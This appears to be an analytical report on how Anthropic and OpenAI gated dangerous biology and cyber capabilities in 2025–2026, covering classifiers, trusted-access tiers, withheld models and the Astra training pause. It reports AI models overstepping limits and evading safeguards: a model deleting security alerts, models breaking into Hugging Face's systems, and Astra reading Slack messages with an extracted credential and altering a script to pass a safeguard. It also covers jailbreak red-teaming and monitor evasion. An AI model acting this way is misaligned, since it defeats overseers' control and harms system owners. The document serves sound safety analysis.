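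The main new safeguard was a set of language models, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic described prohibited, acceptable and in-between uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic concentrated on stopping "universal jailbreaks", ways of writing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards on question after question. It didn't design the classifiers to stop someone from looking up a single fact, such as the formula for sarin, because it thinks an amateur would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a weapon. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions from some of the classifiers.

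Anthropic also had to protect the weights, since a thief could run the model without any classifiers. It added more than 100 security controls, including a rule that employees need a second person's approval to access the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, and hopes eventually to make copying the weights so slow that somebody would notice. These controls target criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. Level 3 isn't meant to stop the most capable thieves, namely sophisticated insiders and government hackers who single out the company.

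There is decent evidence that the classifiers make misuse harder. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public contest to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, only four got answers to all eight, which took them about 50 hours on average. Opus 4's classifiers were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms, so Anthropic warned that they might be weaker.

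Anthropic expected that a good universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. An attacker could still have a working jailbreak on 6 to 12 days of a two-month project, which might be enough time to ask a few dozen questions. But the attacker would have to wait for the next jailbreak whenever an experiment went wrong, and in Anthropic's tests most jailbreaks also made the answers worse.

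### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology. A model is High in this area if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could, and its test results were mixed:

- On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent beat OpenAI's earlier models but scored below the median PhD scientist.
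- On 350 questions about virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score.
- On ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature, it got four right. OpenAI's o3 model averaged 1.5.
- Outside experts found that it could summarise published work on dangerous agents but gave no significant help with designing new ones.
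- Seven other experts tried a version without refusals. They thought it could help graduate students with laboratory experience a great deal, but that its mistakes could set a less experienced person back by months.

OpenAI worried mostly about the trend. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it argued that several small improvements could together push a model past it, even if none looked important alone. This argument avoids the weakness in OpenAI's step-by-step comparisons of GPT-2 versions.

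The company also quizzed people trained in other sciences, with the agent's safeguards on. On abrin, a plant toxin, they averaged 44.7% with ordinary search tools and 50.5% with the agent. On anthrax, they averaged 37.8% with search tools and 36.9% with the agent. The study was only large enough to detect a big effect, and it can't show whether the model had little to offer or its safeguards worked.

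OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to give no detailed practical help with "dual-use" biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a second model allows or blocks the answer. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of what it should have blocked, but about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI accepted these false alarms so that the model would miss less.

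OpenAI's rules restricted biologists more than Anthropic's did, because the dual-use category includes work on vaccines and drugs, and OpenAI was still building the scheme that would give vetted researchers fuller answers. OpenAI kept the precaution in place, and by February 2026 it was routinely treating its recent models as High capability in biology.

### The first High rating in cybersecurity

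In November 2025, OpenAI said it expected its models to reach the High level of cybersecurity capability soon. On February 5, 2026, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a High model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model might be High if it passes all three of OpenAI's sets of tests, and isn't High if it fails any of them.

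GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three tests. It matched the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, on competition puzzles and was slightly better at attacking web applications, scoring 90% against 87%. It improved most in simulated networks, completing 80% of the scenarios, up from 53%. In one scenario it set off security alerts, found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts, which OpenAI hadn't planned for. But it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks, so there was real doubt about the rating. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Altman announced that this was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but he didn't mention the doubt.

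The restrictions were fairly light. Anyone who logged in could use the model's advanced security skills by default, while OpenAI monitored the traffic and sent some risky requests to a less capable model. People who used those skills often had to prove their identity. The model would refuse to help with plainly harmful acts on other people's systems, such as stealing passwords.

### Trusted access and who gets in

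Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for help with a biological weapon, but security workers often write attack code to check whether a flaw is serious and whether a fix works. A strict ban on helping with attack code would therefore hurt the people who defend software.

OpenAI tried checking the customer as well as the request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, announced fewer refusals for people who verified their identity and an invitation for some security teams to apply for more permissive models. OpenAI expected other companies to release equally capable models soon, some with open weights, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

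In April OpenAI expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse software without its source code. The company limited this model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

By May there were three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with requests about a published software flaw.

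| Level | Who could use it | What happened in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General users | Refused to write code that exploits the flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Wrote the code, but refused to use it on a live website |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Built a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on a local copy |

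GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meaningfully better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse fewer requests, so the scheme limited what users could get help with more than it limited access to greater hacking skill.

TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August OpenAI reorganised its security programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers and added another restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. On November 5 OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, which it described in *GPT‑6 Cyber* as "a major leap in security research". Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of fears that it could supercharge attacks, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Keeping a more capable model from the public counts as withholding it, even if a few hundred companies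 eventually get access.

OpenAI chooses the criteria for access to its most permissive models, reviews the applicants and can remove them later, and nobody outside the company has a formal say. Yet in April it wrote that it didn't think it practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted objective criteria and automatic checks. Its identity checks for the lower level of access come fairly close to this.

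An identity check doesn't show what customers intend to do, but it makes criminals easier to ban and find. A trusted customer's agent could still attack the wrong system by mistake, or a thief could take over the account. Since June, OpenAI has required stronger account security from individuals with the most permissive access. OpenAI also tells customers in its developer documentation to check that sensitive actions are within their authorisation, because trusted access doesn't do this for them.

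Vetting may put small software projects at a disadvantage. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that it favours companies with security budgets, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source code their products depend on have to deal with the flaws other people's tools find. OpenAI has partly addressed this by giving free security scans to over 1,000 open-source projects. A scan is less useful than the model itself, but an overworked volunteer may prefer it.

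### What false alarms cost

Programmers had more trouble with the cybersecurity safeguards than you would expect from "narrow" ones. OpenAI tested its monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on difficult examples, including borderline cases and past jailbreaks. The monitor caught 89% of the answers it should have flagged, but only 24% of the answers it did flag belonged in the risky categories. Because OpenAI chose the examples for their difficulty, these figures don't measure how often an ordinary programmer runs into a false alarm.

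Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, found dozens of reported cases in which the monitor had flagged legitimate development work. OpenAI sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, an older model, and after repeated flags it could send all of a user's requests there until the user verified their identity or the restriction lapsed. In a forum thread called *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one user accused OpenAI of taking back access "with false triggers about cybersecurity". Rerouted users lost more capability as OpenAI's newer models improved. When Vaughan (2026) wrote about the subject again in July, OpenAI was still using GPT-5.2 as the fallback, even for people who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol.

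Fixing jailbreaks quickly can also increase false alarms. In one of Anthropic's experiments, retraining a classifier on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the false alarm rate on test sets such as graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless biology would probably solve this.

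### How well the safeguards hold

Determined testers usually get past safeguards switched on before launch. Before GPT-5.3-Codex launched, testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's monitor and found six complete ones, or about one every 230 hours. More skilled groups were faster than this average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. The Decoder reported that the institute later also got past the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5.

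OpenAI had been stricter about biology with ChatGPT agent. The same institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI reported at launch that it had patched them all. OpenAI decided not to delay GPT-5.3-Codex over the six jailbreaks and promised to fix them later. It reasoned that jailbreaks were hard to find, that it would still be monitoring anyone who found one, and that it could respond to those that became public.

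The difference makes some sense, since a biological attack could kill far more people and is harder to defend against. But account bans and monitoring work better against someone who needs weeks of help with laboratory work than against someone who needs a single working exploit right away. OpenAI relied on catching people afterwards in cybersecurity, where it has less time to do so.

### Precaution, or the price of shipping?

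The companies accepted the drawbacks of these safeguards before anyone had proved a danger. Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees in security and related roles, accepted the extra computing cost of running classifiers and turned away some legitimate questions. OpenAI annoyed paying programmers, who can easily switch to a competitor. So competition doesn't always push companies to ignore a risk until it becomes undeniable. Carlsmith's argument relies partly on commercial pressure outweighing uncertain warnings, which it didn't entirely do here.

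On the other hand, the safeguards allowed the companies to sell the models. When tests couldn't clear a model, each company's framework required it to add safeguards, keep testing or hold the model back, and adding safeguards was the most profitable choice. Anthropic had prepared its protections in advance, so the uncertainty about Opus 4 probably didn't delay its release much. OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-Codex to ChatGPT subscribers immediately but left the API for later, perhaps partly out of caution, since API customers can pass on requests from people OpenAI can't identify.

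The second interpretation seems more accurate, mainly because the companies assumed the worst about what a model could do but were much less cautious about whether the safeguards would work. Anthropic's policy requires measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a dangerous capability. Anthropic took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely misuse, and acknowledged that others could reasonably read the words more strictly. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex with jailbreaks it knew about. If a company had demanded as much proof that its safeguards worked as that its models were harmless, it would have launched later or not at all.

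These standards are also voluntary, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out, so the company that wants to sell the model decides whether its safeguards are good enough. In April 2026, OpenAI expected versions of its existing cyber safeguards to be enough for its more powerful upcoming models. By August, it couldn't rule out that one of those models, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

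OpenAI was even less cautious about its own use of GPT-5.3-Codex. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI called this wording ambiguous and said it had meant the rule to apply only to models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do so, but admitted that it lacked robust tests for this ability. This time, it didn't treat the uncertainty as a reason to apply the stricter safeguards. It monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and said that this would not be adequate protection if the rule applied.

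## Why was Claude Mythos Preview kept from the public, and what ended that?

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex with added safeguards, on schedule or close to it. Anthropic was much stricter with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, keeping the whole finished model from the public. Nine weeks later it released a successor that anyone could use, with the most dangerous skills blocked.

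### What Anthropic decided on April 7

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic planned no general release and instead let defenders use the model first, through a scheme also called Project Glasswing. The 12 launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

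Anthropic was worried about how much of an attacker's work the model could do alone. Mythos Preview found software flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, and often wrote the code to exploit them. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. Customers pay for that same strength, so these skills are harder to leave out of a product than voice cloning is.

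Anthropic withheld the model from the public but used it internally. Its *System Card* (2026) records that staff began using an early version on February 24, after the company's first 24-hour review to check that a model wouldn't damage internal systems. By April they were using it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which rated the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Outside partners had to accept terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

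### A decision outside the safety framework

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision to keep the model from the public "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, its safety framework, Anthropic had assessed four dangers: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned behaviour, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and added that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if it released the model to everyone.

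Cyberattacks were not one of the four. Anthropic tested the model's hacking skills separately and withheld the model "largely" because of them, which went beyond what its own rules required. The people who made that decision deserve credit, but it was a weakness in the rules that they didn't cover the danger that worried the company most. As a result, no written policy set out when the restriction should end, and Anthropic could have dropped it at any time without breaking a promise.

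### Was it really about safety?

Anthropic has said that its only motive was safety. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026), a Bloomberg column, reported in May that some sceptics suspected the company simply couldn't serve the extra demand.

This claim has some support. When Anthropic released the successor in June, it included the model in subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers had to buy credits until the company had enough capacity. Anthropic probably had no more computing power to spare in April than in June.

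A shortage of computing power alone wouldn't have required Anthropic to vet its customers, because it could have charged more. It had already set a price for Mythos Preview, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and could have let anyone pay it. A shortage also gave it no reason to forbid partners from using the model for ordinary programming. The June release is even harder to explain by a shortage. The public and restricted versions were the same underlying model at the same price and presumably cost about the same to run, but only vetted customers could get the version with hacking skills.

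The worry about hacking also predated the April decision. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes an accidentally leaked draft announcement that already warned of models exploiting flaws much faster than defenders could respond. A draft announcement is partly marketing, but this one shows that Anthropic didn't invent the concern afterwards to explain a shortage.

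Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it filed its first confidential papers just over a week before the June release, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. A reputation for having the most powerful model, and for handling it responsibly, surely mattered a lot to investors.

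Anthropic didn't make much money from the partners at first. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage, or roughly $2 million each if about 50 organisations shared it equally, after which they would pay. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Three of the partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, were also important to Anthropic's business because they sell access to its models through their clouds. So Glasswing was partly a way of looking after large customers, although companies that run much of the world's software are also the right ones to warn.

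In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said the company never formally planned to make this version generally available. If so, the case differs from that of Voice Engine, which already had prices and a launch date when OpenAI cancelled its launch. Graham also said that feedback from internal testing and a small early group was "overwhelmingly clear", and that Anthropic then decided to launch the model this way. Anthropic probably hadn't settled on any kind of release when the tests alarmed it.

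The evidence is good that safety concerns determined who could use the model's hacking skills, but weaker on why nobody else got the rest of the model for nine weeks. Anthropic hadn't finished the safeguards that would have let it release the rest without those skills, but it might have waited a while anyway for more computers or for a version it could sell more cheaply.

By waiting, Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model. This was easier for Anthropic than it would have been for most companies, because Graham expected rivals to need another 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic was burning a lead and did not expect to drop out of the race. The lead may have been shorter than Graham thought, since Axios also reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model.

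### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview through an existing collaboration with Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws found with the model. Two versions earlier, the same collaboration had led to 22 fixes using Claude Opus 4.6.

Part of that twelvefold increase came from Mozilla's own work. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a system its engineers had meanwhile built. The system sends many copies of a model to search different files, has them test each suspected flaw, and discards duplicates. The engineers had already found a number of serious flaws this way with public models, and they switched to Mythos Preview when they got access to it.

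Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that a user could trigger the flaw through normal browsing, such as visiting a web page. To take over the browser, an attacker would usually still have to get through more than one of Firefox's layers of protection, and Mozilla generally didn't build exploits to test whether the flaws made that possible. It fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

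Mozilla also said it hadn't seen any flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. This is reassuring about the model's limits, but such researchers are scarce and slow, and Anthropic warned that anyone with access to the model could do their work cheaply.

Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (May 22, 2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave no total for how many flaws the partners had fixed. It gave much more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers and have few people to spare.

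| Open-source flaws, as of May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

When people checked the flaws the model reported, about nine in ten were real. The model was less reliable at judging severity, since people confirmed only 62% of the checked flaws as high or critical. If the unchecked flaws are confirmed at the same rate, the search had found almost 3,900 flaws of that severity. Maintainers had patched 75 of the flaws it found.

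The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reviewed the project and found a similarly low patch rate. It counted 1,596 flaws of every severity that Anthropic had reported to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them, or about 6%.

Schneier found it "weird" that so few flaws had been patched and thought there was "something fishy about the data". There may be an ordinary explanation. Anthropic pointed out that maintainers normally get 90 days before it publishes a flaw, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that many were overwhelmed. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and somebody had to check each report first.

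His complaint that Anthropic asked people to trust it is stronger. The company had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and in April it published cryptographic hashes of many of them. These work like digital fingerprints and will let outsiders confirm later that Anthropic had the details in April. But a hash can't show how serious a flaw is. Anthropic worked with six outside security firms to check its findings, and could have let one of them publish an independent account.

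Withholding the model helped Firefox users a great deal, and probably the customers of other large companies. It did less for open-source software, where finding flaws was no longer the slow part. Companies were also using public models for defense. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, far more than open-source maintainers had patched using reports from the stronger Mythos Preview. The companies were fixing their own code, so they didn't need to wait for a volunteer.

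### One model, two sets of safeguards

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, would get access across more than 15 countries. A week later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

It did this by releasing one new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the partners who already had Mythos Preview, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 has classifiers that look for requests in three areas. When they find one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic described the areas as follows:

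- In cybersecurity, the classifiers cover writing exploits and also the other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it. In tests where they blocked requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on such tasks.
- In biology and chemistry they cover most requests, including harmless ones. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about weapons. It widened the block because its new models had become much better at real laboratory problems, such as predicting how a genetic change affects the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.
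- They also look for distillation, where a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Anthropic's stated fear is that somebody would release the copy without safeguards, but this block obviously protects its business too.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered a handover, so most customers lost little, but a biologist could see the notice far more often than a web designer. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

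### Did Anthropic keep to its own condition?

Anthropic said in April that a wider release would require safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and that it planned to try them first on a less dangerous Opus model. It appears to have followed this order, since by May it was running a programme that exempted approved security professionals from some cyber safeguards on its models. Anthropic had also said it would not put Mythos Preview itself on general sale, and it never did. Penn told Nolan that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

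However, the condition included no numerical threshold, and Anthropic alone decided when it was met. The timing also looks odd. On June 2, the company wrote that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" safeguards robust enough for a general release. On June 9, it said that months of improvements had made its safeguards robust enough. The last test results may have arrived that week, but a launch of this size takes longer than a week to prepare.

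Another explanation is that Anthropic relaxed its requirement that safeguards be precise. Its June 2 post described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but very imprecise, since they handed most of biology to an older model. If so, Anthropic made the model less convenient for some users but kept the safeguards strong enough to protect the public, which seems a reasonable trade.

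The tests support the claim that the safeguards are strong, within limits. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. At the rate OpenAI's testers found them in GPT-5.3-Codex, they would have found about four. Anthropic's safeguards were therefore probably harder to beat than OpenAI's, unless its testers were much less skilled. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first look, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all such jailbreaks. It hopes to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

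Fable 5 ended the restriction on most of the model's capabilities but left hacking restricted. This is close to the best outcome for a withheld model, because customers got useful capabilities while defenders kept their head start, at least over attackers who depended on Anthropic's models.

### The restriction since June

US export controls interrupted access to both models soon after the launch. After restoring access, Anthropic loosened some safeguards, updating Fable 5's biology classifiers to reduce false alarms. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program into three levels of access, which security teams can apply for instead of waiting for an invitation. It moved the Glasswing members into one of these levels.

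Anthropic released the current versions on November 9. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they are again one model, with Fable for everyone and Mythos for approved organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the price set for Mythos Preview in April. Fable 5.2 is also back in the ordinary subscription plans now that the shortage that limited them in June has ended, but Anthropic still vets Mythos customers.

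The safeguards now hinder scientists less than they did at launch, at least by one measure. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. Flagged biology questions go to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one that handled them in June.

Flagged cybersecurity questions still go to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic has since released better Opus models. Benchmark results suggest this is because its ordinary models have become good enough at hacking to need restrictions like those on Mythos 5.1, which it had offered only to vetted organisations. On a test of cyberattack scenarios, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams must now apply to use the advanced cyber skills of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as well.

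## Why did OpenAI slow work on Astra, and what had changed when it shipped?

Four months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because people might misuse it, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra, partly because of what the model might do on its own. This case comes closest to the situation in the deployment premise, because OpenAI wanted to sell Astra, its rivals also had strong models, and part of the danger was misalignment. Ordinary subscribers got the model about four weeks after OpenAI first warned about it.

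### From warning to release

OpenAI announced most of the steps itself, mainly in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out that Astra has reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity |
| August 18 | It discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
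| August 28 | It restarts the large run |
| September 1 | It confirms the Critical rating and judges Astra's safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | It releases GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations |
| September 4 | The rollout reaches ChatGPT Plus subscribers |

The date Astra became broadly available is slightly unclear. On September 3, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) still described it as "not yet generally available". The next day, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that the rollout had reached Plus, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. Plus subscribers couldn't use Astra in ordinary chats, and some waited longer because the rollout was gradual. OpenAI gave paying users an extra usage reset for each day they waited, and Altman apologised for a "messy" launch.

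OpenAI first gave Astra to organisations in Daybreak, its security programme. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the early access was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. But they had only about a day before the first Plus subscribers got the model, too little time to fix much software. By comparison, Anthropic's partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview. An OpenAI spokesperson also cited limited computing capacity, so safety wasn't the only reason for the phased release.

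OpenAI's limits on Astra's advanced hacking skills probably did more to protect the public. The company at first let only a small group of testers use those skills, and it planned to extend access to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue.

### What stopped and what carried on

In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI responded by halting frontier model runs on its research computers if the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case what else could safely resume.

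OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training. After August 7, it paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. On August 18, a significant number of the paused jobs were still on hold, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. So did other research and work on customer products, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Forlini also notes that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI believed, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July break-in, which helps explain why it slowed its research but not its work on products.

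The longest hold probably did little to delay the model released in September, because the large training runs that OpenAI held back until late August were for future versions of Astra. The September model's delay seems to have come mainly from the two-week pause and whatever time OpenAI needed to test the model and move its development to more secure systems. OpenAI had never announced a launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the release was delayed.

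### The Critical rating

A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI had only preliminary results and expert opinions, and it treated Astra as if it might meet the threshold.

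By September 1 the evidence was much stronger. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing much less. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

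Experts also had Astra target a well-defended browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

This is stronger evidence for a rating than OpenAI had for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High based on mixed results. OpenAI began taking precautions before the evidence was complete, and the later evidence supported that decision.

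### Two hazards

OpenAI said it had to guard against serious harm both from criminals using Astra to attack important systems and from Astra attacking such systems without being asked. A model can launch an unprompted attack while it is still in training, so keeping Astra from customers would not have been enough.

Altman wrote on August 18 that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) interpreted this as a sign that Astra was misaligned, and quoted Altman telling another journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

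These statements can all be true because "most aligned" only compares Astra with earlier models. The main comparison was with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune (2026). A model can be much better behaved than Sol and still be dangerous, especially if it is better at hacking.

Carlsmith warns about systems that do well in testing and then turn out to have flaws the tests missed. OpenAI already knew that its recent agents could break rules to reach a goal. It had to decide whether a new model that did well in tests had really stopped breaking rules, and the release of a valuable product depended on that decision.

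### The evidence for release

OpenAI based its case for releasing Astra on three protections. It had trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks and to stay within the limits of its tasks, and it had added monitoring to catch failures the training didn't prevent.

For the second layer, OpenAI based a test on the July incident, in which agents had been working on a set of hacking puzzles called ExploitGym. OpenAI took the hardest puzzles and set traps called honeypots in the surrounding computer systems, where a model could get a second answer by attacking something outside its task. Astra never attacked a honeypot, even though it solved the assigned puzzle only 1.3% of the time and so had plenty of reason to cheat.

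OpenAI also tested how the models reacted when something blocked their work. In one test, Auto-review, the second model that checks an agent's commands, had just refused a request. In another, the model got a warning or an "access denied" message. A third gave it a message board full of instructions to do things like disclose private information. OpenAI also simulated how the models would behave on tasks its own staff had given to Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the number of serious problems found in that simulation.

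| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreak attempts seeking help with hacking | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked the honeypots | 56% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by Auto-review | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on the message board | 52% | 0% |
| Serious flags for misalignment in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | 34 |

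A persistent attacker can try more than one jailbreak, which makes the first row less reassuring than it looks. If each jailbreak has an independent 8.5% chance of working on Astra, an attacker who tries eight has about an even chance of at least one success. Against Sol, two tries would have given better than even odds. OpenAI's classifiers and account bans should make a real attack harder than this.

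The last row may be the most useful for predicting ordinary behaviour, because it comes from realistic work. Astra had fewer than half as many serious flags as Sol, but it would still produce about 630 in a million tasks like these. In one case Astra extracted a password-like credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another it changed a script to get past a safeguard on a live system. Socket notes that Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol, even though it had fewer flags overall.

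### What can these tests show?

The tests gave OpenAI good reason to think Astra was safer than Sol in the situations OpenAI tested. Most of the differences are too large to be due to chance. OpenAI built the tests with Auto-review and the warnings after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model to pass those tests.

The honeypot results are much weaker evidence of how often Astra will misbehave elsewhere. Even if OpenAI had run the test 300 times without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The honeypots also covered only two planted services, in puzzles that few customers would give an agent. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to state more clearly that a result of zero doesn't show the model will respect every limit in the real world.

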